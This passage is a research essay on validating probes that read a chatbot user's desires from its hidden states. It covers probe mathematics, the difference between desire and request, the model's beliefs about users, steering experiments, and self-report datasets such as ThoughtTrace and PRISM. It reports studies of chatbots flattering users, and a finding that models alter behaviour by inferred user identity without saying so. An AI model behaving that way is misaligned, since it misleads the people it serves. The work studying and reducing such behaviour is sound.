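# Validating probes of a real person's desires against ground truth

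## What a probe of a person's desires reads

A probe is a small classifier or regression that predicts some property from the numbers a language model computes while it processes text. Researchers have trained probes to predict a word's part of speech, the truth of a statement, the location of a named city and the age of a chatbot's user. Some recent probes are meant to predict what the user wants, such as comfort or information, praise or criticism. A probe that did this well would be useful. For example, chatbots tend to flatter people who want an honest answer, and Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, reduced the flattery by using probes for what the user supposedly wants.

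When a probe outputs "this user wants comfort", it may be right about the user, or only about how the message sounds or what the model has assumed. Validating the probe means comparing its output with what real people wanted, and most of the difficulty is in finding out what they wanted.

### Hidden states and linear probes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, it computes a vector (a list of numbers) called the hidden state. In the models behind most chatbots, the hidden state at a given position depends only on the text up to that position, so the vector at the end of a message is the first that can reflect the whole message. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) studies a small model that computes 29 vectors of 2,048 numbers each at the last position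 of the prompt, before it produces any of its answer.

Researchers differ on which vector to read. Cheng and colleagues average over all positions in the message. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, append an unfinished sentence of the form "I think the age of this user is" and read the hidden state at its last token. The appended sentence prompts the model to guess about the user, so the resulting hidden state is probably biased towards that guess.

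A linear probe is usually a logistic regression on the hidden state:

p = σ(v·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the hidden state, v is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The product v·h is the sum of each number in h times its weight. The function σ maps the total to a number between 0 and 1, so p can serve as a probability, such as the probability that the person wants reassurance. If the target is a score on a scale, the probe can omit σ and predict the score directly.

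Training requires examples labeled with the recorded value of what the probe should predict. For an example with label y (1 or 0), the loss is −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p). The loss is small when the probe gives the recorded answer a high probability and very large when it gives that answer a probability near 0. Training chooses v and b to minimize the total loss plus a penalty on large weights, because a probe with thousands of weights can fit a few hundred examples by chance.

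For the same reason, the probe has to be tested on examples it did not see in training. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses the common method of splitting the questions into five groups, training on four and testing on the fifth, and repeating until each group has been tested. It keeps all the hidden states from one chain of reasoning in the same group, because they resemble each other and separating them would leak answers from training into the test.

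A high test score shows that a weighted sum of the hidden state's numbers predicts the labels. It doesn't show that the model uses that pattern, as *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* points out. More important for validation, the score measures only agreement with the labels, so a probe can score perfectly even if the labels record something other than what people wanted.

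### Desire, request and considered preference

Suppose someone asks a chatbot, "Am I wrong for skipping my sister's wedding?" They want a frank verdict because they are deciding whether to call her and apologise, but a probe classifies the message as "wants reassurance".

The case is invented, but real messages resemble it. Cheng and colleagues used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly, and hundreds of other messages about personal conflicts. In one of those other messages, the writer felt left out when a friend did not invite them to her wedding. The researchers asked the language model Llama-70B for its three most likely descriptions of the writer. It gave the highest weight, 0.5, to "Hurt and Seeking Validation", followed by 0.3 for a writer who was confused and wanted an explanation.

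The request is what the person literally asks for, which in the wedding message is a yes-or-no judgement. The desire is what the person wants in the situation at hand, whether or not they say so. This person wants the judgement they ask for, and the probe goes wrong by inferring a different, unstated desire. Another person could send the same sentence and want only to hear that they are not a monster. Because both people make the same request, scoring a probe against the request cannot show whether it tells them apart.

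Reading requests too literally is also a mistake. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, gives the example of a user who asks for "a word that means happy" and would probably like several. It also gives the opposite example, a user who asks for help with the flow of an essay and does not want its content rewritten. A sensible reader can infer each user's desire from the request, though the two are not identical.

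A considered preference is what the person would want after reflection and knowing the facts. The wedding writer might want comfort tonight but wish next month that someone had been honest with them. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) separates six things an AI system could serve: instructions, expressed intentions, the preferences revealed by behaviour, the preferences a person would have if rational and informed, the person's interests, and values. Request and considered preference correspond fairly well to the first and fourth of these. Desire, as used here, falls somewhere between intentions and revealed preferences.

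The considered preference has a serious drawback as a target for validation, even if it is perhaps what a good chatbot should serve. It describes what someone would want under conditions that may never arise, and Gabriel notes that anyone who infers it must apply a corrective filter to the preferences they observe. Two careful researchers could choose different filters and so label the same person differently. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) also argues that people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons. On that view, a person can give different answers tonight and next month without either being a mistake.

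Published work often blurs these distinctions. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) observes that writers on alignment rarely address the difference between values and preferences explicitly, and that desires and intentions also appear as possible goals for alignment. Anyone validating a probe has to state which of these they are measuring before they collect labels. Otherwise, a probe that predicts requests well can be mistaken for one that predicts desires.

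### From the person to the probe's output

Let W stand for the person's desire and X for the message. The probe's output comes at the end of a chain:

W → X → h(X) → output

A person's desires influence what they write, as do their mood, their manners, and their idea of what one says to a chatbot. The model turns this text, X, into the hidden state h(X), and the probe turns h(X) into a probability, so the probe gets information about the person only through X. For a deployed chatbot, X should cover everything the model receives, including earlier turns of the conversation, the operator's instructions, and any saved notes about the user.

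At the end of this chain, the probe's output may track the framing of X (its wording, tone, topic and genre). People often plead their case in messages that open with "Am I wrong for…", and a probe that has learned this genre will output "wants reassurance" for everyone who writes in it.

The output may instead track the model's belief about the user, whether or not that belief is correct. Chen and colleagues call this the "user model" and read age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from it, but not desires. Cheng and colleagues get closer to desires. They prompted language models to score, from 0 to 1, how far each user was seeking validation, emotional support, objectivity and so on, and then trained probes to predict those scores. Their labels are therefore models' beliefs about users, and in many cases the scores came from GPT-4o or Gemini while the hidden states came from Llama.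 A probe that predicted these labels perfectly would repeat every mistake the scoring model makes about people. Cheng and colleagues also warn that the directions their probes found may capture correlated features of the language, in which case the probes would be reading framing.

Alternatively, the output may track W itself. In the wedding example, the message sounds like a plea and the model may well take it for one, so "wants reassurance" can correctly describe the framing and the model's belief but be wrong about the person.

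A probe's accuracy on what messages convey does not establish that it can read what their senders want. In *They Infer What You Meant*, Kwon (2026) built pairs of messages in which a sender shows off something they made, such as a birdhouse. The messages in each pair are identical except for an opening clause, which conveys pride in one and asks for blunt criticism in the other. A probe on the hidden states of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, distinguished the two kinds with 100 per cent accuracy on phrasings absent from its training data. A classifier that only counted words scored 48 per cent, no better than chance, so the probe detected what the message conveys and not just its vocabulary. But Kwon wrote the messages and fixed each label by the choice of opening clause. Because there were no real senders, the experiment could not test whether the probe would detect someone who asked for bluntness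 while hoping for praise.

For many everyday messages, the distinction makes no practical difference. Most people who write "be blunt" presumably want bluntness, so framing, belief and desire agree, and a probe of any one of them scores well. Only messages where they differ can show which one a probe reads. Such messages exist, since Cheng and colleagues found that people expect objective information from an AI more often than the models assume.

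### What the message gives away

Information theory puts a hard limit on the whole enterprise. The mutual information between two things, written I(W; X), measures how much uncertainty about W disappears, on average, once one knows X. The data-processing inequality states that if W can affect a third thing only through X, then that third thing cannot carry more information about W than X does:

I(W; h(X)) ≤ I(W; X)

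Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) showed in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that a language model's representation of a sentence cannot give a probe more information about the grammar than the sentence itself does. The same argument applies to desires, because processing a message can rearrange what it reveals about its author but cannot add to it.

Suppose 100 people send the wedding question in the same words and with no other context, and 60 of them want reassurance and 40 want a verdict. The model computes the same hidden state each time, so the probe gives the same output for everyone. The probe is most accurate if it always outputs "reassurance", which is right for 60 people, and a bigger model or a better probe can't improve on that. A probe that reports a 0.6 probability of reassurance is perfectly calibrated but still can't distinguish the two groups.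 A 60–40 split leaves 0.97 bits of uncertainty about which of the two a person wants, compared with 1 bit for an even split. The probe can be more accurate only if X contains more information, such as an earlier turn in which the person said they were sick of being humoured.

In chatbot models of the standard design, the hidden state almost always keeps all the information in the message. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with probability one over the random starting weights, different prompts lead to different hidden states at the last token, and that ordinary training preserves this. The researchers ran billions of comparisons on six models without finding a collision, meaning two prompts with the same hidden state, and wrote an algorithm that recovers the exact text from the hidden states of a single layer. One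 can still build a collision by hand, and the proof does not cover models whose numbers have been coarsely rounded to save memory. Outside these exceptions, the inequality becomes an equality. The hidden state holds exactly as much information about W as the message does, so anything it lacks about W is something the person did not write.

Probing hidden states can be useful even though the text has the same information, because that information can be hard to extract from the text. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) points out that a model's representations contain the same information about any task as the original sentence, yet are much more useful to a classifier in practice. Pimentel and colleagues also accept this, but complain that nobody had a good measure of how easy information is to extract. A model trained on vast amounts of human writing has learned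 a good deal about what people who write in a certain way tend to want, and a simple probe with a few hundred labels can use that knowledge. Because this knowledge is about the usual sender of a message, it helps on average but can't distinguish between two people who sent the same message.

A probe can only be as accurate about a person as the information in their message allows, so its raw score means little unless we know that limit. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) proposes interpreting every score relative to a text-only floor, the score a simple classifier gets from the words alone, and an input ceiling, the best score any method could get from the full message.

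### Why ground truth is harder here than for a city

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran the names of 39,585 places around the world through the Llama 2 models, saved the hidden state at the last token of each name, and fitted a linear regression to latitude and longitude. On places held out from training, the regression for the largest model accounted for 91 per cent of the variation in the coordinates. For places within New York City, the figure dropped to 36 per cent. The coordinates came from public databases and do not depend on how a name sounds or on how the model represents the place, so the lower figure for New York is due to the model or the probe rather than to doubt about where the places are.

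No database lists what the wedding writer wanted, and no instrument reads W directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes a desire as a state of mind commonly associated with certain effects. Someone who wants tea tends to make some, enjoys the thought of it, keeps thinking about it, and judges that it would be good. Philosophers disagree about which of these effects makes the state a desire. According to the most widely held theory, it is the disposition to act. According to rival theories, it is pleasure, the appearance of goodness, or the pull on attention.

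This hardly matters for tea, because the effects occur together, but with the wedding question they can conflict. Offered two replies, the writer might choose the gentle one and feel relieved on reading it, yet sincerely say that an honest verdict would have been better. An action-based theory gives weight to the choice, while a theory based on goodness gives weight to the judgement. Every label a researcher can collect from this person records one such effect, along with any error from the wording of the question or the options offered. If the probe disagrees with the label, the disagreement alone does not show which of the two is wrong about the person.

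## Deciding whether the target is the person or the model's belief about the person

When a probe outputs "wants reassurance" for a wedding writer who wanted a verdict, either the model misjudged the writer or the probe misread the model's belief. A better probe would fix only the second error. Before collecting labels, a validator has to decide whether the labels should record what the person wants, what the model believes the person wants, or both.

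### Two errors in one accuracy figure

Take a desire with two possible values, reassurance or a verdict. Let a be the probability that the model's belief matches what the person wants, and c the probability that the probe's output matches the model's belief. The probe is right about the person if both matches hold. It is also right if both fail, because with only two values the second error undoes the first. If the errors are independent,

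accuracy = a·c + (1 − a)(1 − c)

With a = 0.7 and c = 0.9, this gives 0.63 + 0.03 = 0.66, so the probe is correct for 66 per cent of people.

Someone who knows only the 66 per cent cannot work back to a and c. Swapping the two values gives the same accuracy, as these counts for 100 people show:

| Model's belief matches the desire | Probe matches the belief | Probe is right about the person | People if a = 0.7, c = 0.9 | People if a = 0.9, c = 0.7 |
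| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| yes | yes | yes | 63 | 63 |
| yes | no | no | 7 | 27 |
| no | yes | no | 27 | 7 |
| no | no | yes | 3 | 3 |

Both columns contain 34 mistakes. When a is 0.7, the probe correctly reads a mistaken belief in 27 of them, and a perfect probe of the model's beliefs would raise the accuracy to only 70 per cent. When a is 0.9, a perfect probe would raise it to 90 per cent. The formula can be rewritten as 2 × accuracy − 1 = (2a − 1)(2c − 1), so any pair of a and c that makes the right-hand side 0.32 gives the same accuracy. One example is a perfect probe of a model that is right about people 66 per cent of the time.

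The assumption of independent errors can also fail. With a and c fixed at 0.7 and 0.9, the probe's accuracy could be anywhere from 60 to 80 per cent, depending on whether it disagrees with the model's belief where the belief is right or where it is wrong. At 80 per cent, every disagreement corrects a mistake, so the probe is a better guide to people's desires than the model's belief is, though it would look slightly faulty as a measure of that belief. This could happen if someone trained the probe on people's own reports and it picked up information in the hidden state that the model does not use when it replies.

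Researchers can tell the two targets apart by getting two labels for each message, one from the person and one from the model, and counting how often each of the four combinations occurs.

### Labeling the model's belief

*Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, Transluce, 2025) infers a model's belief about a user from how the model answers follow-up questions, and calls this the revealed belief. For example, if a user mentions the Eiffel Tower and then asks for the exchange rate with the US dollar, the model quotes the rate against the euro. If the model answers a question about renewing a driver's licence by naming an office in Tokyo, it has treated the user as living in Japan.

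To turn this into a label, the researchers append a follow-up question to the conversation and sample several answers. For each exchange, a second model, GPT-4.1-mini, picks the attribute value that the answer assumed from a list that includes "none of the above". The researchers shuffle the list and average each value's probability over shuffles and answers. The value with the highest average is the revealed belief.

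Calling this a belief makes sense only if it predicts more than the answer it was inferred from. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested this for beliefs in general, by checking whether a single quantity inferred from a model's outputs predicts how it will respond to new prompts. They found that "belief" is a useful description for highly capable models and generally less useful for weaker ones. If a model's answer about driving licences implies that the person is in Japan, and its answer about weekend trips implies Peru, there may be no single belief for a probe to read.

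Choi and colleagues deal with inconsistency by discarding data. Their training set is synthetic and covers 80 attributes, such as how often the user exercises. Each example pairs a system prompt (the operator's instructions to the model) that indicates the attribute with a user question whose answer depends on it. They kept an example only if the revealed belief matched the intended value and was more probable than when the system prompt was empty. The second condition removes cases where the model was following a default, such as assuming that users live in the United States. For Llama-3.1-8B, about 79,000 of 399,000 examples met both conditions, and in all of these the model's belief is correct by construction.

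The researchers trained a decoder on this data. It does the job of a probe but is much larger, since it is a second copy of the language model, fine-tuned to answer questions in ordinary English about hidden states that the researchers insert into its input. They can ask it what nationality the model has inferred for the user, or ask about an attribute that was not in its training data.

The more informative test used PRISM, a collection of real chatbot conversations whose participants also answered a survey about themselves. These conversations contain only faint clues about the user, and a follow-up question can easily create the belief it is supposed to reveal. When the researchers asked for a third-person story about the user, the Llama models almost always wrote about a woman. In Llama-3.1-8B, requests for a Wikipedia-style biography box and for an obituary avoided a heavy gender bias.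 The researchers kept a conversation if both answers implied the same gender, even if the survey contradicted it. For other attributes, and for the larger Llama-3.1-70B, every prompt they tried was heavily biased. The comparison of the model's beliefs with the truth about real people therefore covers only gender in one fairly small model.

The decoder matched users' stated gender 61 per cent of the time, while asking the model directly matched it 56 per cent of the time. The decoder matched the model's revealed belief 73 per cent of the time. A linear probe trained on stated gender predicted the revealed belief less well than the decoder did, although researchers commonly train probes on users' true attributes to find out what a model believes. A probe trained that way learns to predict the person's attribute, so its errors are poor evidence of what the model got wrong.

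The two figures together don't establish how often the model was right about its users. If gender is treated as having two values and both percentages come from the same conversations, the revealed belief could match the stated gender in 34 to 88 per cent of them. The match would be 88 per cent if the decoder was wrong about the user every time it differed from the model's belief, and 34 per cent if it was right every time it differed. If the decoder's errors about the belief were independent of the model's errors about the user, the match would be 74 per cent, but nothing guarantees that independence.

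Revealed belief is harder to obtain for desires than for gender or nationality. An answer about renewing a licence has to name a place, but few follow-up questions require the model to take a position on whether the wedding writer wants comfort. A gentle reply is the most obvious evidence that the model thinks the writer wants gentleness, but a model trained to be gentle with everyone would give the same reply. Choi and colleagues' comparison with an empty system prompt suggests a partial remedy, which is to check whether the reply is gentler than the reply to the same message without the emotional details.

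### Probes of what the model assumes people want

Cheng and colleagues' probes, which predict models' assumptions about users, are the closest published work to a desire probe. They cover nine dimensions, seven of which are things a person might want: emotional support, companionship, a sense of belonging, information and guidance, practical help, validation, and objectivity. The other two are whether the user is right and whether the user knows more about the situation than the model.

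They trained 63 linear probes, one per dimension for each of seven pairings of a scoring model with a model that supplied the hidden states. On average, the probes on Llama-70B accounted for 64 per cent of the variation in the scores, and those on Llama-8B for 50 per cent. Emotional support was the easiest dimension to predict, at 91 per cent on Llama-70B.

The researchers also measured how well the probes separated high-scoring messages from low-scoring ones. They used AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen high-scoring message above a randomly chosen low-scoring one, so chance is 0.5. On Llama-70B, the average AUC was between 0.81 and 0.85, depending on which model supplied the scores. Only scores above 0.7 counted as high and only those below 0.3 as low, so these figures leave out messages with ambiguous scores.

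These results measure agreement between the probe and a model's stated assumptions. To check whether the assumptions were reasonable, Cheng and colleagues had three annotators rate 90 messages on the same nine dimensions. The scores from the largest models reached an AUC of about 0.72 against these ratings. They did best on emotional support, at about 0.9, and much worse on objectivity-seeking, at 0.60 to 0.69, which is a serious weakness for detecting that the wedding writer wants a frank verdict. The annotators were also guessing from the text, so their ratings show whether models and other readers interpret messages alike, and the people who wrote the messages might have disagreed with both.

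The assumptions a model states may also differ from the beliefs its behaviour reveals. Cheng and colleagues found that asking a model to state its assumptions before replying can make the reply more sycophantic, so the question may alter what it measures. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites a Transluce study, *User awareness in frontier models*, as finding that leading models change their behaviour according to who they infer the user is but rarely mention the inference.

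Cheng and colleagues then asked why models so often assume that people want validation. They suspected that models learn from conversations between humans, but that people want something different from a machine. They recruited crowdworkers to judge 50 posts from the Reddit forum on bad behaviour and 48 pairs of short questions, which GPT-4o wrote and the researchers checked by hand. In each pair, one question seeks reassurance ("Does my resume look okay? I'm embarrassed by it") and the other asks for a critique. Three people labeled each question in each of two conditions, choosing among informational support, esteem support such as validation, and emotional support such as comfort.

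In the human condition, the crowdworkers said what kind of support the asker was mainly seeking. In the AI condition, they imagined putting the same question to an AI system and said what kind of support they would mainly expect. For the questions that indirectly ask for reassurance, the share of answers naming esteem or emotional support fell from 94 per cent in the human condition to 58 per cent in the AI condition. For the Reddit posts, it fell from 68 to 54 per cent. For the questions that ask for a critique, the share naming information hardly changed, going from 80 to 77 per cent. The models' average validation-seeking scores for the reassurance questions and the posts were above 0.72, roughly as would be expected for messages between humans.

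The comparison is flawed because the two conditions differ in more than the listener. One question is about what the asker seeks and the other is about what the crowdworker would expect to get, and a person can want comfort from a chatbot while expecting only information. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that reported expectations may differ from preferences. They also ran a second task that avoids most of this problem, in which annotators inferred the author's intent for the same kinds of text, described as either a "message" or a "user message to an AI". The annotators again assigned more information-seeking and more practical help-seeking to messages described as addressed to an AI.

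So the gap between the two conditions probably reflects a difference in how people use chatbots. But in both experiments people judged questions that someone else, or GPT-4o, had written. The results show that a model's assumptions about people who write to AI systems can be wrong on average, but not what the writer of any given message wanted. That must vary between messages, because 58 per cent is far from both 0 and 100.

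### Explaining the model and serving the person

Choi and colleagues argue that a representation of the user should match the model's beliefs rather than reality, because they want to explain how the model behaves. Holmov and colleagues go further and write that a model's belief about its user has no external ground truth. The model's belief is the right target for explaining behaviour. If a model comforts someone who wanted a verdict, it may well have done so because it believed they wanted comfort. A probe that correctly output "wants a verdict" would not explain the comforting reply.

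In an extreme case from *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) retrained copies of Qwen3-32B on invented articles about why people use AI systems. Every set of articles described the same tasks, but in one set the users mostly wanted to exploit others. The copy trained on that set attributed negative intent to 78 per cent of benign requests, compared with at most 2 per cent of the same requests for the original model and the other copies. A good probe of the model's belief should therefore give drastically different output on that copy, while a good probe of what the sender wants should give the same output on every copy, so the same labels cannot be right for both.

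A probe that matches the model's belief about a person doesn't help serve that person if the belief is wrong, and there is evidence that models are often wrong about real users. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) had a language model list users' lasting traits and preferences from their past conversations, then asked human annotators whether the conversations supported each item. The share that annotators found problematic was 22 percentage points higher for real conversations than for synthetic ones. When the researchers had GPT-5.4 sort the reasons for 1,225 uncertain items, just over half were overgeneralisations, such as concluding from one translation request that the user is learning French. Another 16 per cent confused the content of a task with facts about the user, such as inferring from a made-up cover letter that the user had worked in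 marketing for five years.

Even when the model had relevant information about the user, annotators judged its personalised replies no better than generic ones in 54.6 per cent of cases. Language models acting as judges gave the personalised replies inflated scores. Zhang and colleagues' annotators were not the users, and they agreed only modestly about which items the conversations supported (a kappa of 0.31, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). A user might also welcome an inference that a stranger finds unsupported.

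The two targets coincide where models judge people accurately, and that accuracy seems to depend on the subject. MIT News' *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* describes a study that collected two weeks of people's everyday conversations with a model. When explaining politics, models mirrored a user's views more only if they could infer those views accurately from the conversation. When giving personal advice, four of the five models became more agreeable with the added context. If a user has made a political opinion clear, it may matter little whether a label records the person's opinion or the model's belief about it. The distinction may matter more for personal advice, such as advice about a wedding.

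The choice of target also affects what a developer can honestly tell the user. A probe that matches the model's belief is enough to support the display "the assistant assumes you want reassurance", which users can learn from even if the assumption is wrong, but "you want reassurance" needs validation against the person. Cheng and colleagues suggest letting users see and override the model's assumptions. If researchers logged the overrides, they would have a record of where the model's belief differed from the person's desire, at least for users who correct it.

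### What steering can show

Researchers often support a probe by steering, which means adding a multiple of the probe's direction to the hidden states while the model generates a reply:

h′ = h + α·v

Here v is the probe's direction and α sets the strength of the push along it, with negative values pushing the opposite way. If v represents the model's belief that the user wants comfort, a positive α should make the reply more comforting.

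A probe can read information that the model never uses, so anyone who wants to explain the model's behaviour also needs evidence that the model uses that information. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) used probes to read models' beliefs about which flights a user prefers. The researchers could not tell from the probes whether these beliefs affected the models' predictions, so they then altered the beliefs directly.

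Choi and colleagues found that decoders that read a model's hidden states about equally well can differ in how well they steer the model. They adjusted the hidden states until the decoder gave a new answer about the user, for example Lebanon instead of Switzerland, and then checked whether the model's behaviour changed to match. A decoder that read all layers could usually steer the model. One that read a single middle layer was about as accurate, and its answers changed as intended, but the model's behaviour changed much less. If the researchers had checked only the decoders' answers, they would have concluded that both methods worked.

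Cheng and colleagues scored steered replies for emotional validation, indirectness, and acceptance of the user's framing, which are three kinds of sycophancy. Steering towards assumptions such as emotional support-seeking made replies more validating for nearly all probes, and steering towards information-seeking or practical help-seeking made them less so. The correlations between steering strength and validation were mostly above 0.89 in absolute value. Because these are rank correlations over a handful of strengths, they show that the effect was steady but don't measure its size. Acceptance of the user's framing changed little overall. Steering with probes trained on sycophancy itself reduced sycophancy about as much as steering with the assumption probes, but did more damage to the general quality of the replies.

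Cheng and colleagues predicted that using one probe to push the model towards "this user wants objectivity" would reduce sycophancy, but replies became more indirect. They suggest that a model with less emphasis on objectivity gives more opinionated and therefore more direct answers. Even if so, the direction did not have the effect its name suggested. They also asked the steered models to state their assumptions again. The stated assumption moved as intended for 17 of the 27 probes on Llama-70B and for only 15 of the 36 on Llama-8B. Some of the steering may therefore have changed the style of the reply without changing the belief. Cheng and colleagues also warn that their results do not establish a unique internal state behind the assumptions.

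Steering one of a model's beliefs about its user can also change others. Holmov and colleagues trained a method to find directions that change what a model answers about its user. On Llama-3.1-8B, their directions flipped the targeted answer in 78 per cent of cases, compared with 21 per cent for directions taken from the ordinary hidden states and 13 per cent for random ones. But they also flipped, on average, 37 per cent of the answers about untargeted attributes. A change in behaviour after steering could therefore come from the targeted belief or from any of the others that changed.

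The link between a model's belief and its behaviour can also depend on the rest of the model. Kumar and colleagues gave their retrained models 300 requests for advice. The copy trained to expect exploitative users assumed more validation-seeking and less interest in objectivity than the other models did. On Cheng and colleagues' account, this should have made it more sycophantic, but its replies were the least sycophantic on all three measures. This may be because it expected manipulation, as 36 per cent of its descriptions of users included words about manipulation, coercion or the like, compared with at most 8 per cent for the other models. Retraining changes many things at once, so this result does not refute the steering results, but it makes it risky to assume that a direction will have the same effect in a different model.

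Even a perfect steering result would not show whether the probe is right about people, because the experiment changes the hidden state and measures the reply without measuring what the person wanted. Steering towards comfort makes the reply to the wedding message more comforting whether its author wanted comfort or a verdict. If 100 messages each came with a record of what the author wanted, shuffling the records among the messages would reduce the probe's accuracy against them to about chance but leave the steering results unchanged.

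A steering experiment tests what a message's author wanted only if the author judges the replies. A researcher could steer one reply towards comfort and another away from it, then ask the author which was closer to what they wanted. A general preference for the comforting reply would not validate the probe. People whose messages the probe classifies as "wants comfort" would have to choose that reply more often than other people do. If both groups choose it equally often, the steering works but the probe has not distinguished people who wanted comfort from those who didn't.

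## Asking people what they want

The most direct way to find out what someone wanted is to ask them. Unlike the judgements of Cheng and colleagues' crowdworkers, a self-report comes from the person who wrote the message, so two people who sent the same words can give different answers. How useful the answer is depends on when the researcher asks, what form the answer takes, and whether the question is about the message or the person's life in general.

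### Timing, form and scope

The hidden state at the end of a message exists before the model has replied, so the label should record what the person wanted at that moment. Asking people what they want just before they write comes close to this. But someone who has just typed "I want an honest verdict" will probably put something similar in the message. Such messages reveal more about what the person wants, so a probe will score better on them than on messages from people who weren't asked.

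Asking people what they wanted after they get a reply doesn't affect their original message, but the reply may have changed their minds, and people can miss such changes. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which participants wrote essays against their own views, believing they had freely chosen to, and then shifted their opinions towards the essay. When the experimenters asked what they had thought a week earlier, the participants gave their new opinion, while a control group remembered correctly. In the same way, a wedding writer who enjoys a kind reply could sincerely report having wanted kindness all along.

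Asking during the conversation shortens the delay. It also interrupts the person, who soon learns to expect the question.

Open-text answers let people name a desire that the researcher did not foresee, but someone then has to sort the answers into labels. If a language model does the sorting, its assumptions about what people want can influence the labels meant to check them.

Fixed scales give numbers directly, but the numbers partly depend on the scale. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, had 1,500 people rate chatbot replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The ratings bunched at the two ends and at the midpoint, where the slider started. Participants also rated how important it was that an AI be factual, fluent and helpful, and each quality averaged between 86 and 89 out of 100. If nearly everyone gives the same answer, a probe has little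 variation to predict. Making people choose between two attractive things, such as comfort and a frank opinion, should produce more varied answers.

Asking about life in general takes fewer questions, since one answer covers all of a person's messages, but that answer may not apply to a given message. In PRISM, the qualities that people called important in the survey correlated only weakly with the qualities they later said had decided their choice of reply. Kirk and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that people struggle to state preferences in the abstract and that some conversations never touch on the quality in question. For example, someone who cares a great deal about safety might use every conversation to ask about recipes.

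The same hidden states can also predict a person's average answer much better than their answer at one moment, or the reverse. Soni, Chitale and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of LLMs-based Hidden States as Author Representations*, predicted feelings, not desires, from short essays, and tested only on people absent from the training data. American service workers had written about how they felt and rated their mood, usually several times a day. With hidden states from the small model GPT-2, the predictions correlated 0.60 with mood at the time of a single essay and 0.75 with a person's average mood. For empathy, which another group reported after reading news articles, the correlation was higher for a single essay (0.69) than for a person's average (0.52). A good score on people's general tendencies is therefore a poor guide to how well a probe would predict what they want at a particular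 moment.

### Private notes during real conversations

For *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) collected self-reports from 1,058 people during 2,155 conversations, each with one of 20 language models. Participants chose two everyday tasks and spent up to ten minutes on each. They could click a button below each of their own messages to note why they had sent it, and one below each reply to note their reaction. They wrote 10,174 notes, which the chatbot never received. In one conversation, a person opened with an ordinary request for help preparing for a trip, and their note showed that they were an inexperienced traveller and anxious about going abroad.

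To test how much of this a reader could infer from the conversation, Jin and colleagues had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 guess each note in one sentence. A different model scored each guess from 1 to 5 for how closely its meaning matched the note's. The average was 2.93 for reasons and 2.54 for reactions, where 3 means the guess captured part of the note but not its core. Reactions were harder to guess even though the models could usually see what the user wrote next.

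One sentence can identify the right general desire but miss the particulars, so a probe of a few broad desires could still be good despite these scores. But the scores suggest that the conversation often isn't enough to determine the author's reasons.

The notes also helped to predict behaviour. When the three models predicted a user's next message from the conversation alone, their predictions averaged 21.6 out of 100 for similarity to the real message. Adding the notes raised the average to 30.6. Language models judged the similarity here too, but the gain is evidence that people were not just writing filler to satisfy the researchers.

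The notes also contained about 1,000 instances of dissatisfaction with a reply, while the messages in the same conversations contained 450. People who don't complain may therefore still be dissatisfied.

*ThoughtTrace* contains no probe of desires. Its "linear probe" is a classifier that distinguishes notes from messages using text embeddings rather than a chatbot's hidden states. But the dataset would suit a desire probe well. Each note belongs to a particular message, and each note's writer had a real task. Participants wrote about ten notes each on average, so a researcher can keep whole people out of training. The researcher can also run the full conversations through any model with downloadable weights and save the hidden state at the end of each user message. Relationships is among the nine topics that each appear in more than 5 per cent of conversations, so there should be at least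 a hundred or so conversations roughly like the wedding one.

A validator would have to code the notes again for desires. GPT-5.4 sorted the reasons into seven types, and the most common was the motivation or goal behind the task (36.9 per cent). Only two types describe what the person expected from the reply: content expectations (11.5 per cent) and style expectations (5 per cent). The coders should probably see only the note, so that the message's framing cannot influence the label. At least four in ten messages and replies have no note, and these may differ from the ones people wrote about.

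Jin and colleagues acknowledge that expecting to write notes may change how people chat, and that the notes can contain only what people are conscious of. Their participants were paid recruits from Prolific, an online research panel, rather than people who had come to a chatbot unprompted. The sample skewed towards under-35s and people with degrees, which the researchers consider typical of frequent AI users.

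### Surveys joined to conversations

PRISM has less data about each message but more about the person who wrote it. Its 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, completed a survey and then held up to six conversations each, for a total of 8,011 conversations with 21 models. In each conversation, up to four models answered the opening message, the participant rated each answer, and the model with the highest rating continued the conversation. A pseudonymous identifier links every rating to the participant's survey answers.

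Many of the survey fields are demographic, including the gender field that Choi and colleagues compared with a model's beliefs. These fields concern what people want or value:

| Field | When people filled it in | What it records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions for an AI, in the person's own words | once, before the conversations | how they want an AI to behave in general |
| Importance of factuality, creativity, safety and so on | once, before the conversations | general preferences, on sliders |
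| Description of values and guiding principles | once, before the conversations | what matters to them in life |
| Ratings of replies | during each conversation | how much they liked what the models offered |
| Reasons for choosing a model | after each conversation | which qualities of its reply mattered here |
| Open feedback, including what an ideal interaction would look like | after each conversation | what they liked, missed or would change |

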